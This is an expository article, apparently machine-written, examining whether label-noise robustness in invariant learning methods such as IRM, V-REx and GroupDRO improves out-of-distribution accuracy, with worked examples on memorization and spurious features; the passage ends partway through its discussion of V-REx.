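# Whether the noise robustness of invariant learning methods improves out-of-distribution accuracy on real-world datasets

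## The methods compared and the question about them

A classifier that does well on data like its training data often does much worse when the data change, such as on photographs from a new place or comments about a different group of people. Researchers call success on such data out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. Invariant learning is one family of methods that aim for it by training on data from several sources and adding a penalty when a classifier works differently from one source to the next. Some of these methods are also robust to wrong labels in the training data. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, asked whether that robustness makes them more accurate than ordinary training when the data change.

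Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use photographs of cows and camels to illustrate the underlying problem. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because the background predicts the label in the training data.

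Their solution is to keep track of where the photographs came from. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% of those in another. Shuffling the two collections together would hide the fact that the link between grass and cows varies by country, while the shape of a cow does not. A classifier that has to work the same way in both collections should therefore rely on shape.

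### Environments, features and wrong labels

Each of those two collections is an environment, a subset of the training data collected or constructed under one set of conditions and marked as such. The data in an environment might all come from one country, hospital or camera, or share one drawing style.

Qiao and Low divide the information in an input into three parts. Invariant features, such as the shape of the animal, have the same relation to the true label in every environment. Spurious features, such as the background, predict the label in training, but their relation to it can change. The strength of that relation, γ, is the share of training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Everything else is a nuisance feature, such as the exact pattern of pixels in the grass, which has nothing to do with cows but differs from one photograph to the next. Nuisance features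 matter because a large network can use them to recognize individual training photographs.

That capacity becomes a problem when labels are wrong. The label noise rate, η, is the probability that a label has changed to a wrong class. If a photograph of a cow is labeled "camel", no general rule about animals explains the label, so a network can fit it only through the nuisance features of that photograph. This is memorization, which Qiao and Low measure as the trained network's accuracy on the mislabeled training examples, counting the wrong label as correct.

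The stated justification for noise rates of 10% or 25%, which may seem artificial, is that inputs often lack some of the information that the label depends on. Even the best classifier would then disagree with some labels, and in training those examples act much like mislabeled ones. This seems reasonable, but real ambiguity is rarely spread evenly across examples the way randomly injected noise is.

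In a subpopulation shift, every kind of example in the test data also appears in training, but in different proportions. Cows on sand, for instance, are rare in training and common in the test data. In a domain shift, the test data are of a kind absent from training, such as sketches when the training data are all photographs. For subpopulation shifts, researchers group the examples by label and spurious feature (cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, camels on sand) and report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. Each environment, here a country, contains all four groups, and it is usually easier to record where a photograph came from than to annotate its background.

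High average accuracy can hide a failure on a small group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network on photographs of birds. It got 97.3% of the test images right on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. On photographs of faces, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

### What each method minimizes

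Rₑ(f) is the average loss of a classifier f on environment e. Ideally, each method would minimize the largest Rₑ(f) over all environments, including those that nobody has collected data from. That maximum is impossible to compute, so each method instead minimizes a quantity that it can compute from the training environments.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), simply adds up the training losses:

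minimize Σₑ Rₑ(f)

Qiao and Low ran their experiments in DomainBed, software that draws the same number of examples from every environment at each training step. This matters for the comparisons because even ERM then makes some use of the environment labels. If one environment consists of a rare group, ERM trains on that group as often as on the common ones.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the classifier into two parts, a representation Φ that turns the input into features and a final classifier w that turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues then add a constraint:

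minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

The constraint rules out a representation that keeps only the background. The background predicts the label more reliably in one country than in the other, so the best classifier on top of it is more confident there, and no single w is best in both. A representation of shape satisfies the constraint because the same w is best everywhere. The constraint can rule out features only if the environments differ. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so every feature looks invariant across them.

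This problem is very hard to solve as it stands, because checking the constraint means solving a separate optimization problem for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the whole classifier, and w is a number that multiplies its output and is fixed at 1 during training. The slope measures whether scaling the outputs up or down would lower the loss in that environment. If the slope is zero in every environment, the classifier is, on the whole, neither overconfident nor underconfident in any of them. Fixing w loses nothing in principle, since Φ can absorb any rescaling, but the substitute is still weaker than the original constraint. For example, a representation that outputs zero for every input has zero slope, and only the ordinary loss term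 keeps training away from it. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, invariance across enough sufficiently different training environments implies invariance across all environments, but they could not extend the proof to the nonlinear networks people use in practice.

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty, variance risk extrapolation (V-REx):

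minimize Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f))

The variance is over the losses in the m training environments, and β sets its weight. When β is zero, V-REx is the same as ERM. The penalty relies on the loss changing linearly with the mix of data. If a classifier has the same loss when the background matches the label 80% of the time and 90% of the time, it will also have that loss at 70% or 10%. One drawback is that training may have to raise the loss in the easier environment to make the losses equal. Another is that V-REx does not distinguish an environment that the classifier fits badly from one whose labels are inherently noisier, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge.

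Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) minimizes the worst training loss instead of the sum:

minimize maxₑ Rₑ(f)

Sagawa and colleagues take the maximum loss over groups, while Qiao and Low take it over whatever training environments the dataset provides. GroupDRO has no term that discourages memorization. A network that has fitted every training example has zero loss in every group, so GroupDRO has nothing left to improve. On the face photographs, Sagawa and colleagues got the same 41.1% worst-group accuracy from GroupDRO as from ERM under standard training. When they used a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights, which kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, GroupDRO reached 86.7%, against 37.8% for ERM.

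Mixup, the last method in the comparison, trains on blends of pairs of examples and their labels and does not penalize differences between environments.

A small example shows how these objectives can rank the same two classifiers differently. Suppose the background matches the recorded label in 80% of the photographs in one environment and 90% in the other. In both, a quarter of the recorded labels are wrong, so the animal's shape matches the recorded label 75% of the time. The example compares a classifier that uses only the background, and always gives its answer a probability of 85%, with one that uses only the shape and always gives its answer a probability of 75%. The table gives their cross-entropy losses, with λ and β both set to 100. Lower is better in every row.

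| | Background only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, background matches 80% | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Loss, background matches 90% | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| ERM objective | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| GroupDRO objective | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| IRMv1 objective | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| V-REx objective | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| Loss on new data, background matches 10% | 1.72 | 0.56 |

The background classifier has a lower ERM objective than the shape classifier, even though it fails badly on the new data. It also has a lower GroupDRO objective, because background predicts the label better than shape even in the training environment where background is less reliable. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that minimizing the worst training loss is equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the training losses, and no such weighting helps when background is the better predictor in every environment. IRMv1 and V-REx favor shape, but only because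 the penalty weights λ and β are large. Before multiplication by these weights, the penalties on the background classifier are only 0.015 and 0.0075, respectively. Qiao and Low report that in practice the better-performing models use penalty weights above 100.

If every label in this example were correct, the shape classifier could reach a loss near zero and would win in every row, including ERM's. Wrong labels can favor a spurious feature without any memorization, as they do in this table, by making the invariant feature look less reliable than it is. Memorization is another way they can cause the same error.

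### The datasets

The percentages in that example come from Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They put digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, flipped each label with probability 25%, and then assigned a color, red or green, based on the resulting label. The color agrees with that label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Because the color is assigned after the flip, it predicts the recorded label in training better than the digit's shape can, however much data one collects. Qiao and Low vary the flipping rate between 0 and 25%.

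Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds, the set of bird photographs mentioned above, by pasting cutouts of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. About 95% of the 4,795 training images have the matching background, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, with 162,770 in the training set. The task is to tell whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. Being a man is an excellent predictor of the label, since about 98% of the men are not blond, but being a woman is a poor predictor of blondness because about three quarters of the women are not blond either. The smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 images.

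CivilComments, the only text dataset, is used to predict whether a comment is toxic. Its usual version has 16 overlapping groups based on eight identities. Qiao and Low reduce these to four, using only the black identity and the toxicity label.

Each of these three real datasets has two versions, which differ in how the environments are set up. In the plain version, each group is its own environment, so full group information is available to every method. The second version, marked with a plus sign (Waterbirds+, CelebA+, CivilComments+), has two environments. Each contains half of every majority group, but the first has one third of each minority group and the second has two thirds. The plus versions are closer to what a practitioner would have and to Colored MNIST.

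The remaining four datasets involve domain shifts. Researchers usually train on three environments and test on the fourth, repeat this with each environment as the test set, and average the results.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | four photograph collections: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 |
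| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | wild animals photographed by camera traps at four locations |

### Ordinary training as a strong baseline

By 2020 there were dozens of methods for OOD generalization, and their inventors had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare them under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods, including ERM, IRM and GroupDRO, on seven datasets: Colored MNIST, the four in the table above, and two others. They tried 20 random settings for every method and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

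No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. When they chose the settings on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and GroupDRO 65.5%. The best of the nine was CORAL, which matches the statistics of features across environments and averaged 67.2%. Their ERM also beat the best published results on several datasets, for instance 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They suspected that this was due to a bigger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes) and careful tuning. They concluded that a good baseline had removed most of the apparent gains from the specialized methods, but did not claim that those methods could never do better.

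Colored MNIST was the exception. When settings were chosen on the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they were chosen on data from the test environment, the scores rose to 70.2% and 58.5%. The whole improvement came from the environment where the color reverses, in which IRM rose from 10.1% to 65.2% and ERM from 10.0% to 30.0%. Classifiers that use color have the highest accuracy on the training environments, so choosing settings by that measure rejects the networks that learned shape. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider choosing on test data a valid way to benchmark, because no such data are available in real use. Qiao and Low do assume a small validation set from the test distribution, which gives the invariant learning methods a chance they might not get in deployment.

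Later comparisons gave mostly similar results. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx, which was not among the original nine methods, on four of the DomainBed datasets and found its accuracy about the same as ERM's, with 85.8% against 85.7% on PACS and 66.7% against 67.5% on OfficeHome. Qiao and Low list several more studies, up to 2023, in which ERM or a simple variant of it stayed competitive. In one of them, Idrissi and colleagues (2022) found that balancing the data is enough to get competitive worst-group accuracy. Others, including Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), argued that ERM already learns good enough features, and that retraining only the network's last layer is enough to deal with spurious correlations.

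### From wrong labels to accuracy in three steps

Qiao and Low varied the number of wrong labels, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not do. If IRM and V-REx have an advantage only when labels are noisy, a comparison on mostly clean data could miss it. The advantage would improve OOD accuracy only if three conditions all hold.

The penalties must reduce memorization. One can check this by comparing how often networks trained with and without a penalty reproduce the wrong labels in their training data. A penalty could fail to reduce memorization because it is too weak, or because there was little memorization to begin with, which is plausible for a pretrained network that needs only brief further training.

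Less memorization would then have to reduce reliance on spurious features. A network could ignore every wrong label in the training set and still tell cows from camels by the grass, so this step needs an argument for why fitting wrong labels should push a network toward using the background. The argument also has to hold for real photographs, where the invariant feature may or may not be harder to learn than the spurious one.

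Finally, relying less on spurious features must raise OOD accuracy, and whether it does depends on the test data. It does when the background has become misleading, as the color has in Colored MNIST. If the background still predicts the label fairly well at the new location, relying on it less may lower accuracy. If the new data are sketches, the errors may have little to do with backgrounds.

When many of the labels in Colored MNIST are wrong, IRM and V-REx clearly beat ERM. The advantage mostly disappears on photographs and text, so at least one of the three steps must fail for those datasets.

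## How label noise pushes ordinary training toward spurious features

Qiao and Low give a mathematical reason to expect that memorizing wrong labels makes ERM rely more on spurious features. They use a classifier simple enough that the argument consists mostly of counting examples.

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026), Jo, Kim and colleagues described the combination of wrong labels and spurious correlations as largely underexplored. They found that flipping 10% of the training labels at random lowered GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.6% to 72.9%. The drop alone doesn't show whether the classifier started relying more on the background or just became worse at recognizing birds.

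### A classifier with room to memorize

The classifier in the argument is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total decides between the two classes, +1 and −1:

f(x) = w_inv·x_inv + w_spu·x_spu + w_nui·x_nui

The three terms are for the invariant, spurious and nuisance features. The nuisance features are random numbers, and they far outnumber the training examples. This makes the classifier overparameterized, meaning it has enough weights to fit any labels, including wrong ones. ERM trains the classifier on the pooled data without using environment labels.

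Training can memorize an example that is hard to fit by adding a small multiple of that example's nuisance features to w_nui. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so this changes the example's score but hardly affects the scores of other examples.

Many different sets of weights therefore fit the training data perfectly, and the question is which of them gradient descent finds. Soudry and colleagues (2018) proved that, for logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate, the weights converge in direction to the solution of this problem:

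minimize ‖w‖² subject to ỹᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here ỹᵢ is the recorded label, which may be wrong, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Gradient descent moves toward the perfect fit with the smallest weights.

Memorization uses up some of that weight. Because the nuisance vectors are nearly perpendicular, each memorized example adds a separate amount to ‖w‖². Qiao and Low treat this amount as a constant, C. If a nuisance vector has squared length L, then moving its example's score by t adds t²/L, so memorizing adds less to ‖w‖² when examples have more individual detail (a larger L).

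### Counting the examples to memorize

Qiao and Low compare an invariant classifier, which uses only invariant and nuisance features, with a spurious classifier, which uses only spurious and nuisance features. Each has to memorize the examples whose labels its main feature predicts incorrectly. For the spurious classifier, these include some correctly labeled examples.

Suppose that the spurious feature agrees with the true label on a share γ of the n training examples, and that each label then flips with probability η. (In Colored MNIST the color follows the flipped label instead, which changes the counts.) Qiao and Low assume that the invariant features separate the two classes perfectly before any labels flip. The invariant classifier then has to memorize only the mislabeled examples:

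nη

The spurious classifier has to memorize two kinds of examples: cows on sand with the correct label, and cows on grass with the wrong one. A cow on sand with the label "camel" is no trouble, because the misleading background happens to match the wrong label. The total is:

n[(1−γ)(1−η) + γη] = n(1−γ+(2γ−1)η)

With 1,000 training examples and γ = 0.99, the expected counts are as follows.

| Noise rate η | Invariant classifier memorizes | Spurious classifier memorizes | Difference |
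|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 400 | 402 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Noise greatly increases the number of examples each classifier has to memorize, but the increase is nearly the same for both. At a noise rate of 25%, about 247.5 of the 990 majority examples have wrong labels, and both classifiers have to memorize all of them. They differ only on the ten minority examples. On average, the spurious classifier has to memorize the 7.5 that still have the right label, and the invariant classifier has to memorize the 2.5 that have the wrong one. The invariant classifier's advantage falls from ten examples to five, the same as it would be without noise if there were only five minority examples.

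To get the total size of the weights, one has to add what each classifier spends on its main feature. Let I be the squared size of the invariant classifier's weights on the invariant features, and S the squared size of the spurious classifier's weights on the spurious features. The totals are approximately

invariant classifier: I + nηC

spurious classifier: S + n(1−γ+(2γ−1)η)C

Subtracting one from the other gives Theorem 4.2. With high probability, the invariant classifier has weights at least as large as the spurious classifier's if

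I − S ≥ n(1−γ)(1−2η)C

The right-hand side is the difference in the table multiplied by C. It shrinks as the noise rate rises and as the spurious correlation gets stronger, so either change makes the condition easier to meet.

At every noise rate up to 50%, the spurious classifier has at least as many examples to memorize as the invariant one, so it can be the smaller of the two only if the invariant features need larger weights. Suppose that I − S is 7C. Without noise, the invariant classifier is smaller by 3C, and at a noise rate of 25% it is larger by 2C. If I − S were 4C, the invariant classifier would be smaller at both rates, and if I − S were 12C, it would be larger at both. So going from no noise to 25% noise changes which classifier is smaller only if I − S is between 5C and 10C. With γ = 0.85, the average in Colored MNIST, the corresponding range for 1,000 examples is 75C to 150C.

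### The simulation

Qiao and Low tested the idea on artificial data with 1,000 training examples, γ = 0.99, five invariant features, five spurious features and 3,000 nuisance features. Only ten training examples were in the minority, five from each class. Without noise, logistic regression still classified minority examples in the test set almost perfectly. As the noise rate increased, the minority error rose much more than the majority error. Adding training data reduced both errors, even though some labels were still wrong.

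In a version with one invariant and one spurious feature, the boundary between the classes tilted further toward the spurious feature as noise increased. The main results barely changed when Qiao and Low mixed all the features with a random projection, so those results do not depend on each feature having its own inputs.

Qiao and Low also trained the invariant and spurious classifiers separately and measured their weights. The spurious classifier had larger weights than the invariant one without noise, but tended to have smaller weights at higher noise rates. This switch fits the theorem, but something other than the memorization counts may have caused it. The simulation gave the invariant and spurious features the same number of dimensions and the same variance, so I − S should be about zero and the theorem's condition should fail at every noise rate below 50%. One possible cause is the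 small penalty on weight size that they used in training, since a classifier that can't easily fit its data can end up with smaller weights under such a penalty.

Real training can also mix the two kinds of features, as Qiao and Low acknowledge. They aimed only to find one classifier that ERM would favor over the invariant one. If a mixture has even smaller weights, ERM still will not arrive at the purely invariant classifier. This argument is correct, but it does not establish how much the noise changes the mixture.

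A stripped-down case has an exact answer. Suppose that the invariant feature is always +1 or −1 according to the true class, that the spurious feature is always +1 or −1 according to the background, and that all nuisance vectors are perpendicular with squared length L. Let p be the weight on the invariant feature and q the weight on the spurious one. If the noise rate is the same in both groups, the smallest weights that fit all the recorded labels satisfy

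p + q = (1−2η) · 2n_maj / (L + 2n_maj)

p − q = (1−2η) · 2n_min / (L + 2n_min)

where n_maj and n_min are the numbers of majority and minority examples. With 990 and 10 examples and L = 20, the weights are p = 0.745 and q = 0.245 without noise. At a noise rate of 25% both are half as large, and their ratio is exactly the same.

So in this case the classifier uses the background even when every label is correct, and wrong labels do not make it use the background relatively more. They can still raise the minority error, because the useful weights shrink while the memorized part of w_nui grows, and that part acts as random interference on new examples. Minority examples start with a smaller score (p − q rather than p + q), so the interference pushes them across the boundary first. The tilt in Qiao and Low's pictures probably comes from variation within the features, which this case leaves out.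 When the invariant feature is a bit unreliable, averaging it with the spurious one helps more once wrong labels penalize large weights.

### What more data can fix

With unlimited data the problem disappears, as Qiao and Low also prove. Suppose that a classifier gives the true class probability p. A correctly labeled example pulls p up toward 1 and a mislabeled one pulls it down toward 0. With cross-entropy loss, the average slope with respect to the true class's score is

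(1−η)(p−1) + ηp = p − (1−η)

This is zero when p = 1−η. At a noise rate of 25%, the best classifier therefore gives the true class a probability of 75% and still picks the right class every time. Using the background as well cannot improve its predictions, because the shape already determines the true class and the flips are random. When γ = 0.99, the spurious classifier would disagree with 25.5% of the recorded labels and the invariant one with 25%, which are the memorization counts expressed as error rates.

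Label noise thus does not harm ERM in expectation for any noise rate below 50%. It causes harm when the dataset is finite and the model has enough weights to memorize it, because training can then push the loss below the level that the noise would otherwise impose.

It is less clear how quickly more data helps. The right-hand side of the theorem's condition depends on n through n(1−γ), the number of minority examples, so another thousand cows on grass would add nothing to it. Qiao and Low conclude that a larger dataset should gradually undo the harm, but the right-hand side grows only if the larger dataset has more minority examples. The simulation kept γ fixed, so the minority grew along with the majority.

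The left-hand side may grow too. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, fitted linear classifiers to random features of MNIST digits and found that separating the classes required larger weights as they added training examples. They suspected that bigger samples contain more rare and difficult examples. If I grows faster than the number of minority examples, more data could push training further toward the spurious classifier. There is also evidence from pretrained models, discussed later, that more data can worsen OOD error.

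### The same failure with correct labels

Researchers had already explained ERM's reliance on spurious features without assuming any wrong labels. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) observed that larger models can do worse on minority groups. On CelebA, worst-group test error was 25.6% for their smallest network and above 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data. They had weighted the examples so that each group counted equally in the training loss, but this does not help a linear classifier that can fit all the training data, because the perfect fit with the smallest norm is the same with or without this reweighting.

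Their explanation also rests on counting memorized examples, but they assume that the invariant feature is a noisy measurement of the class and the spurious feature a very precise one. A classifier that uses the invariant feature then has to memorize a constant fraction of the whole training set, while one that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority. If the minority is small enough, the spurious classifier memorizes fewer examples. This never happens in Qiao and Low's version, so they need the extra assumption about I and S, but they do not have to assume that the spurious feature is the more reliable measurement.

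The theorem Sagawa and colleagues proved covers mixed classifiers as well as the two pure ones. It gives a worst-group error of at least two thirds in the overparameterized case, but it requires some extreme conditions, including a minority of no more than one example in 2,001. As a remedy, they discarded majority examples until the groups were balanced. A large model trained on the remaining data, less than 5% of the total, did about as well as a small model trained on all of it, which again suggests that the balance between the groups can matter more than the amount of data.

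Nagarajan and colleagues made the task even easier by assuming that the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly. In the simplest such dataset, with one invariant and one spurious feature that each take two values, the classifier with the smallest weights does not use the spurious feature. In real data, however, some examples are harder than others, so separating a large group by shape, the invariant feature, takes larger weights than separating a small one. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the background, the spurious feature, for the majority and relying on shape only for the minority.

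They turned this saving into a bound. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate just the minority using invariant features, divided by the size needed to separate everyone. If the spurious feature is +1 or −1, its weight is at least

1 − 2√r

When r is 1/16, for example, the weight is at least one half. Reversing the background then lowers an example's score by at least 1, enough to erase the whole margin of an example that only just met the requirement. Qiao and Low leave this kind of mixture out of their comparison. Their results fit it reasonably well, since wrong labels reduce the number of useful minority examples, and a smaller minority is easier to handle separately.

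Memorization matters in this setting even if every label is right. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on data where the background agreed with the label 90% of the time and gave a signal five times as large as the animal did. When individual examples had no unique details, the classifier relied on the background first but later switched to the animal, because it could not otherwise fit the 10% of examples whose background disagreed with the label. When examples did have such details, the classifier memorized that 10% and kept relying on the background. The paper proves that in the limit the first classifier gets every new example right, while the second predicts the label that usually goes with the background.

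This is good evidence for the general link between memorization and spurious features. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) adds some evidence from deep networks, where altering individual neurons substantially reduced accuracy on minority groups with little effect on majority groups. But these classifiers memorize unusual examples with correct labels. A method that prevents memorization of wrong labels therefore helps here only if it also stops the network from memorizing minority examples.

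### Assumptions that real data may break

The assumption that invariant features separate the classes perfectly is stronger than it may appear. Qiao and Low defend it by treating any remaining ambiguity as label noise. But no feature can predict a random label flip, whereas if fog hides an animal's shape, grass in the picture is real evidence that it is a cow. When shapes are ambiguous, ERM would use the background even with unlimited data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a spurious feature can lower the loss on test data that resemble the training data. Qiao and Low's theorem does not cover ambiguous shapes, and they accept that the analogy with label noise is incomplete.

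Gradient descent also takes a very long time to reach the smallest-weight solution. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that, even when the final classifier would ignore the spurious feature, that feature's share of the score can shrink only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving the share that remains after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps. They confirmed the effect in neural networks by copying majority images until the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one. The copies added no information and did not change the smallest-weight solution, but the networks relied more on the spurious feature. A network trained for a few thousand steps may therefore use the background for reasons unrelated to the weight comparison in Theorem 4.2.

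In Qiao and Low's informal account of training, the classifier first finds the spurious feature, then either memorizes the leftover examples or learns the invariant feature. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic problems fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones, the reverse of what researchers usually expect. Those networks processed the whole dataset at every step, so the result may not apply to most image classifiers, which don't. The order doesn't affect a linear classifier's final solution, but it could matter a lot for a network whose training stops early.

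The most doubtful assumption is that the invariant features need the larger weights. A cow's outline plausibly needs larger weights than a green background because it is more complicated, but the size of a weight also depends on the scale of the feature it multiplies. Making a feature five times as large cuts the weight it needs to a fifth, and the squared weight to a twenty-fifth, without changing how informative the feature is. Bayat and colleagues set that scale by hand. In a deep network, the earlier layers set it, so the assumption could hold for the same photographs in one network and fail in another.

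## How the IRM and V-REx penalties resist memorizing wrong labels

Under ERM, the gradient from a mislabeled example keeps moving the network toward the wrong label until the network predicts it. Qiao and Low argue that the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties can reverse the direction of that gradient. They compare the methods' gradients, which determine the direction and size of each training step, rather than the final solutions, partly because the loss tends to oscillate without settling under a strong penalty.

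### One example under IRMv1

With two classes, 0 and 1, the network turns an input into a single number φ, called the logit, and gives class 1 the probability σ(φ) = 1/(1 + e^−φ). A logit of 0 means 50%, and a positive logit favors class 1. If the recorded label is y, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to φ is

σ(φ) − y

When y is 1 this slope is always negative, so every ERM step raises φ. The pull weakens only as the probability nears 100%.

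IRMv1 adds λ times a squared slope, taken with respect to the number w that multiplies the output. For a single example that slope is φ(σ(φ) − y). Differentiating λ times its square with respect to φ, and adding the ERM slope, gives

(σ(φ) − y) · α(φ), where α(φ) = 1 + 2λφ[σ(φ) + φσ(φ)(1−σ(φ)) − y]

An IRMv1 step is therefore an ERM step multiplied by α. If α is above 1, the network fits the label faster than under ERM, and if α is negative, the step moves the prediction away from the label. The table gives some values of α for y = 1 and λ = 100.

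| Logit φ | Probability of the recorded label | α |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 187 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | −25 |
| 1 | 73% | −13 |
| 1.26 | 78% | about 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 37 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 28 |

α is negative for logits φ between about 0.01 and 1.26, and the upper end approaches 1.28 as λ grows. The penalty for one example is zero at φ = 0, peaks at 7.8 near φ = 1.28, and then falls back toward zero. The ordinary loss at φ = 0 is only 0.69, so small steps cannot move the example past this peak. Qiao and Low conclude that a strong penalty generally keeps the network from becoming confident about individual training examples, and so from memorizing the mislabeled ones.

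The formula is correct, but it supports that conclusion less well than it seems to. Past its peak at 1.26, the penalty speeds up fitting, so a large step that moved an example beyond that point would make memorization faster than under ERM. The formula also depends only on the logit and the recorded label, so the penalty slows the fitting of correctly labeled examples just as much as mislabeled ones.

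The logit's final value of about +0.01 is also a problem, because it is slightly on the side of the recorded label. Qiao and Low count a wrong label as memorized if the network predicts it, however narrowly. If every example behaved as the formula describes, the network would predict every wrong label and score 100% on their measure of memorization.

Qiao and Low hypothesize that only patterns that work for most of the data can cross the hill, which would explain how the network still learns anything useful. A formula for a single example cannot confirm this because it doesn't include the other examples.

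### The penalty on a whole environment

The actual IRM penalty squares the average slope over an environment, so the slopes of different examples can cancel. Arjovsky and colleagues recommend estimating it by multiplying the averages from two separate random batches, so no example's slope is multiplied by itself. Qiao and Low leave out the averaging for simplicity. Putting it back takes only a few more lines, but neither those lines nor the worked numbers that follow from them appear in either paper.

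Let s be the logit in favor of the recorded label, so that s is positive when the network predicts that label and negative when it predicts the other one. For an environment with n examples, the average slope is

G = −(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(1−σ(sᵢ))

The derivative of sᵢ(1−σ(sᵢ)) is (1−σ(sᵢ))(1−sᵢσ(sᵢ)), and the ERM slope for example i is −(1/n)(1−σ(sᵢ)). Dividing the full IRMv1 slope by the ERM slope gives the multiplier for example i:

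αᵢ = 1 + 2λG(1 − sᵢσ(sᵢ))

This is the same as before if the environment has one example, but with many examples, G depends on all of them. G is negative when the network is underconfident in that environment and positive when the network is overconfident.

Suppose that a quarter of the labels are wrong and that the network uses only the shape of the digit or animal, with a logit of size a in favor of the true class every time. Then

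G = a(σ(a) − 0.75)

This is zero when σ(a) is 75%, or a = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so a network that has memorized nothing and is as confident as the noise warrants has no penalty. The single-example formula, which squares each example's slope separately before averaging, would give the same network a large penalty of about 23 when λ = 100, even though this is the classifier IRM is supposed to find.

The penalty also vanishes at complete memorization, where every s is large and positive and s(1−σ(s)) approaches zero (it is below 0.0005 at s = 10). Qiao and Low acknowledge that complete memorization is still a valid local minimum for both IRM and V-REx, since the loss is then zero in every environment.

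The real penalty can resist memorization as training moves from the first of these states to the other, and unlike the single-example version, it treats correct and wrong labels differently. Suppose an environment has 1,000 examples, 250 of them mislabeled, and a shape-only network at 75% confidence memorizes k of the wrong labels, also at 75% confidence. The network now predicts more than 75% of the recorded labels correctly, so it has become underconfident, and G = −1.10k/1000. With λ = 100, memorizing four labels is enough to make the multiplier for the other 246 mislabeled examples negative, at −0.12, while the multiplier for the correctly labeled examples is still 0.85.

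However, the network can avoid the penalty by becoming more confident about everything, which removes the underconfidence. This also lowers the ordinary loss once the network has memorized some labels. If confidence rises in step with the number of memorized labels, the penalty stays at zero throughout.

| Wrong labels memorized, out of 250 | Recorded labels predicted | Confidence at which the penalty is zero | Ordinary loss |
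|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| 125 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0.38 |
| 225 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0.12 |
| 250 | 100% | approaches 100% | approaches 0 |

The loss falls all the way along this route. The penalty resists memorization that outpaces the network's confidence, which may slow memorization considerably, but nothing in the objective makes the network stop at 75%. With two environments, the network must also memorize about the same share of wrong labels in each if a single level of confidence has to suit both.

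If the network is overconfident, G is positive and the multiplier for mislabeled examples rises above 1, so the penalty increases the pressure to fit their wrong labels. If the shape-only network has logits of size 2 (88% confidence), the multiplier for a mislabeled example is about 66. The penalty reduces overconfidence mostly by shrinking all the logits, but fitting some of the wrong labels also reduces it.

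### How V-REx weights the environments

V-REx does not look at confidence at all, only at the loss of each environment. Qiao and Low write its objective with averages:

(1/m) Σₑ Rₑ + (λ/m) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄)²

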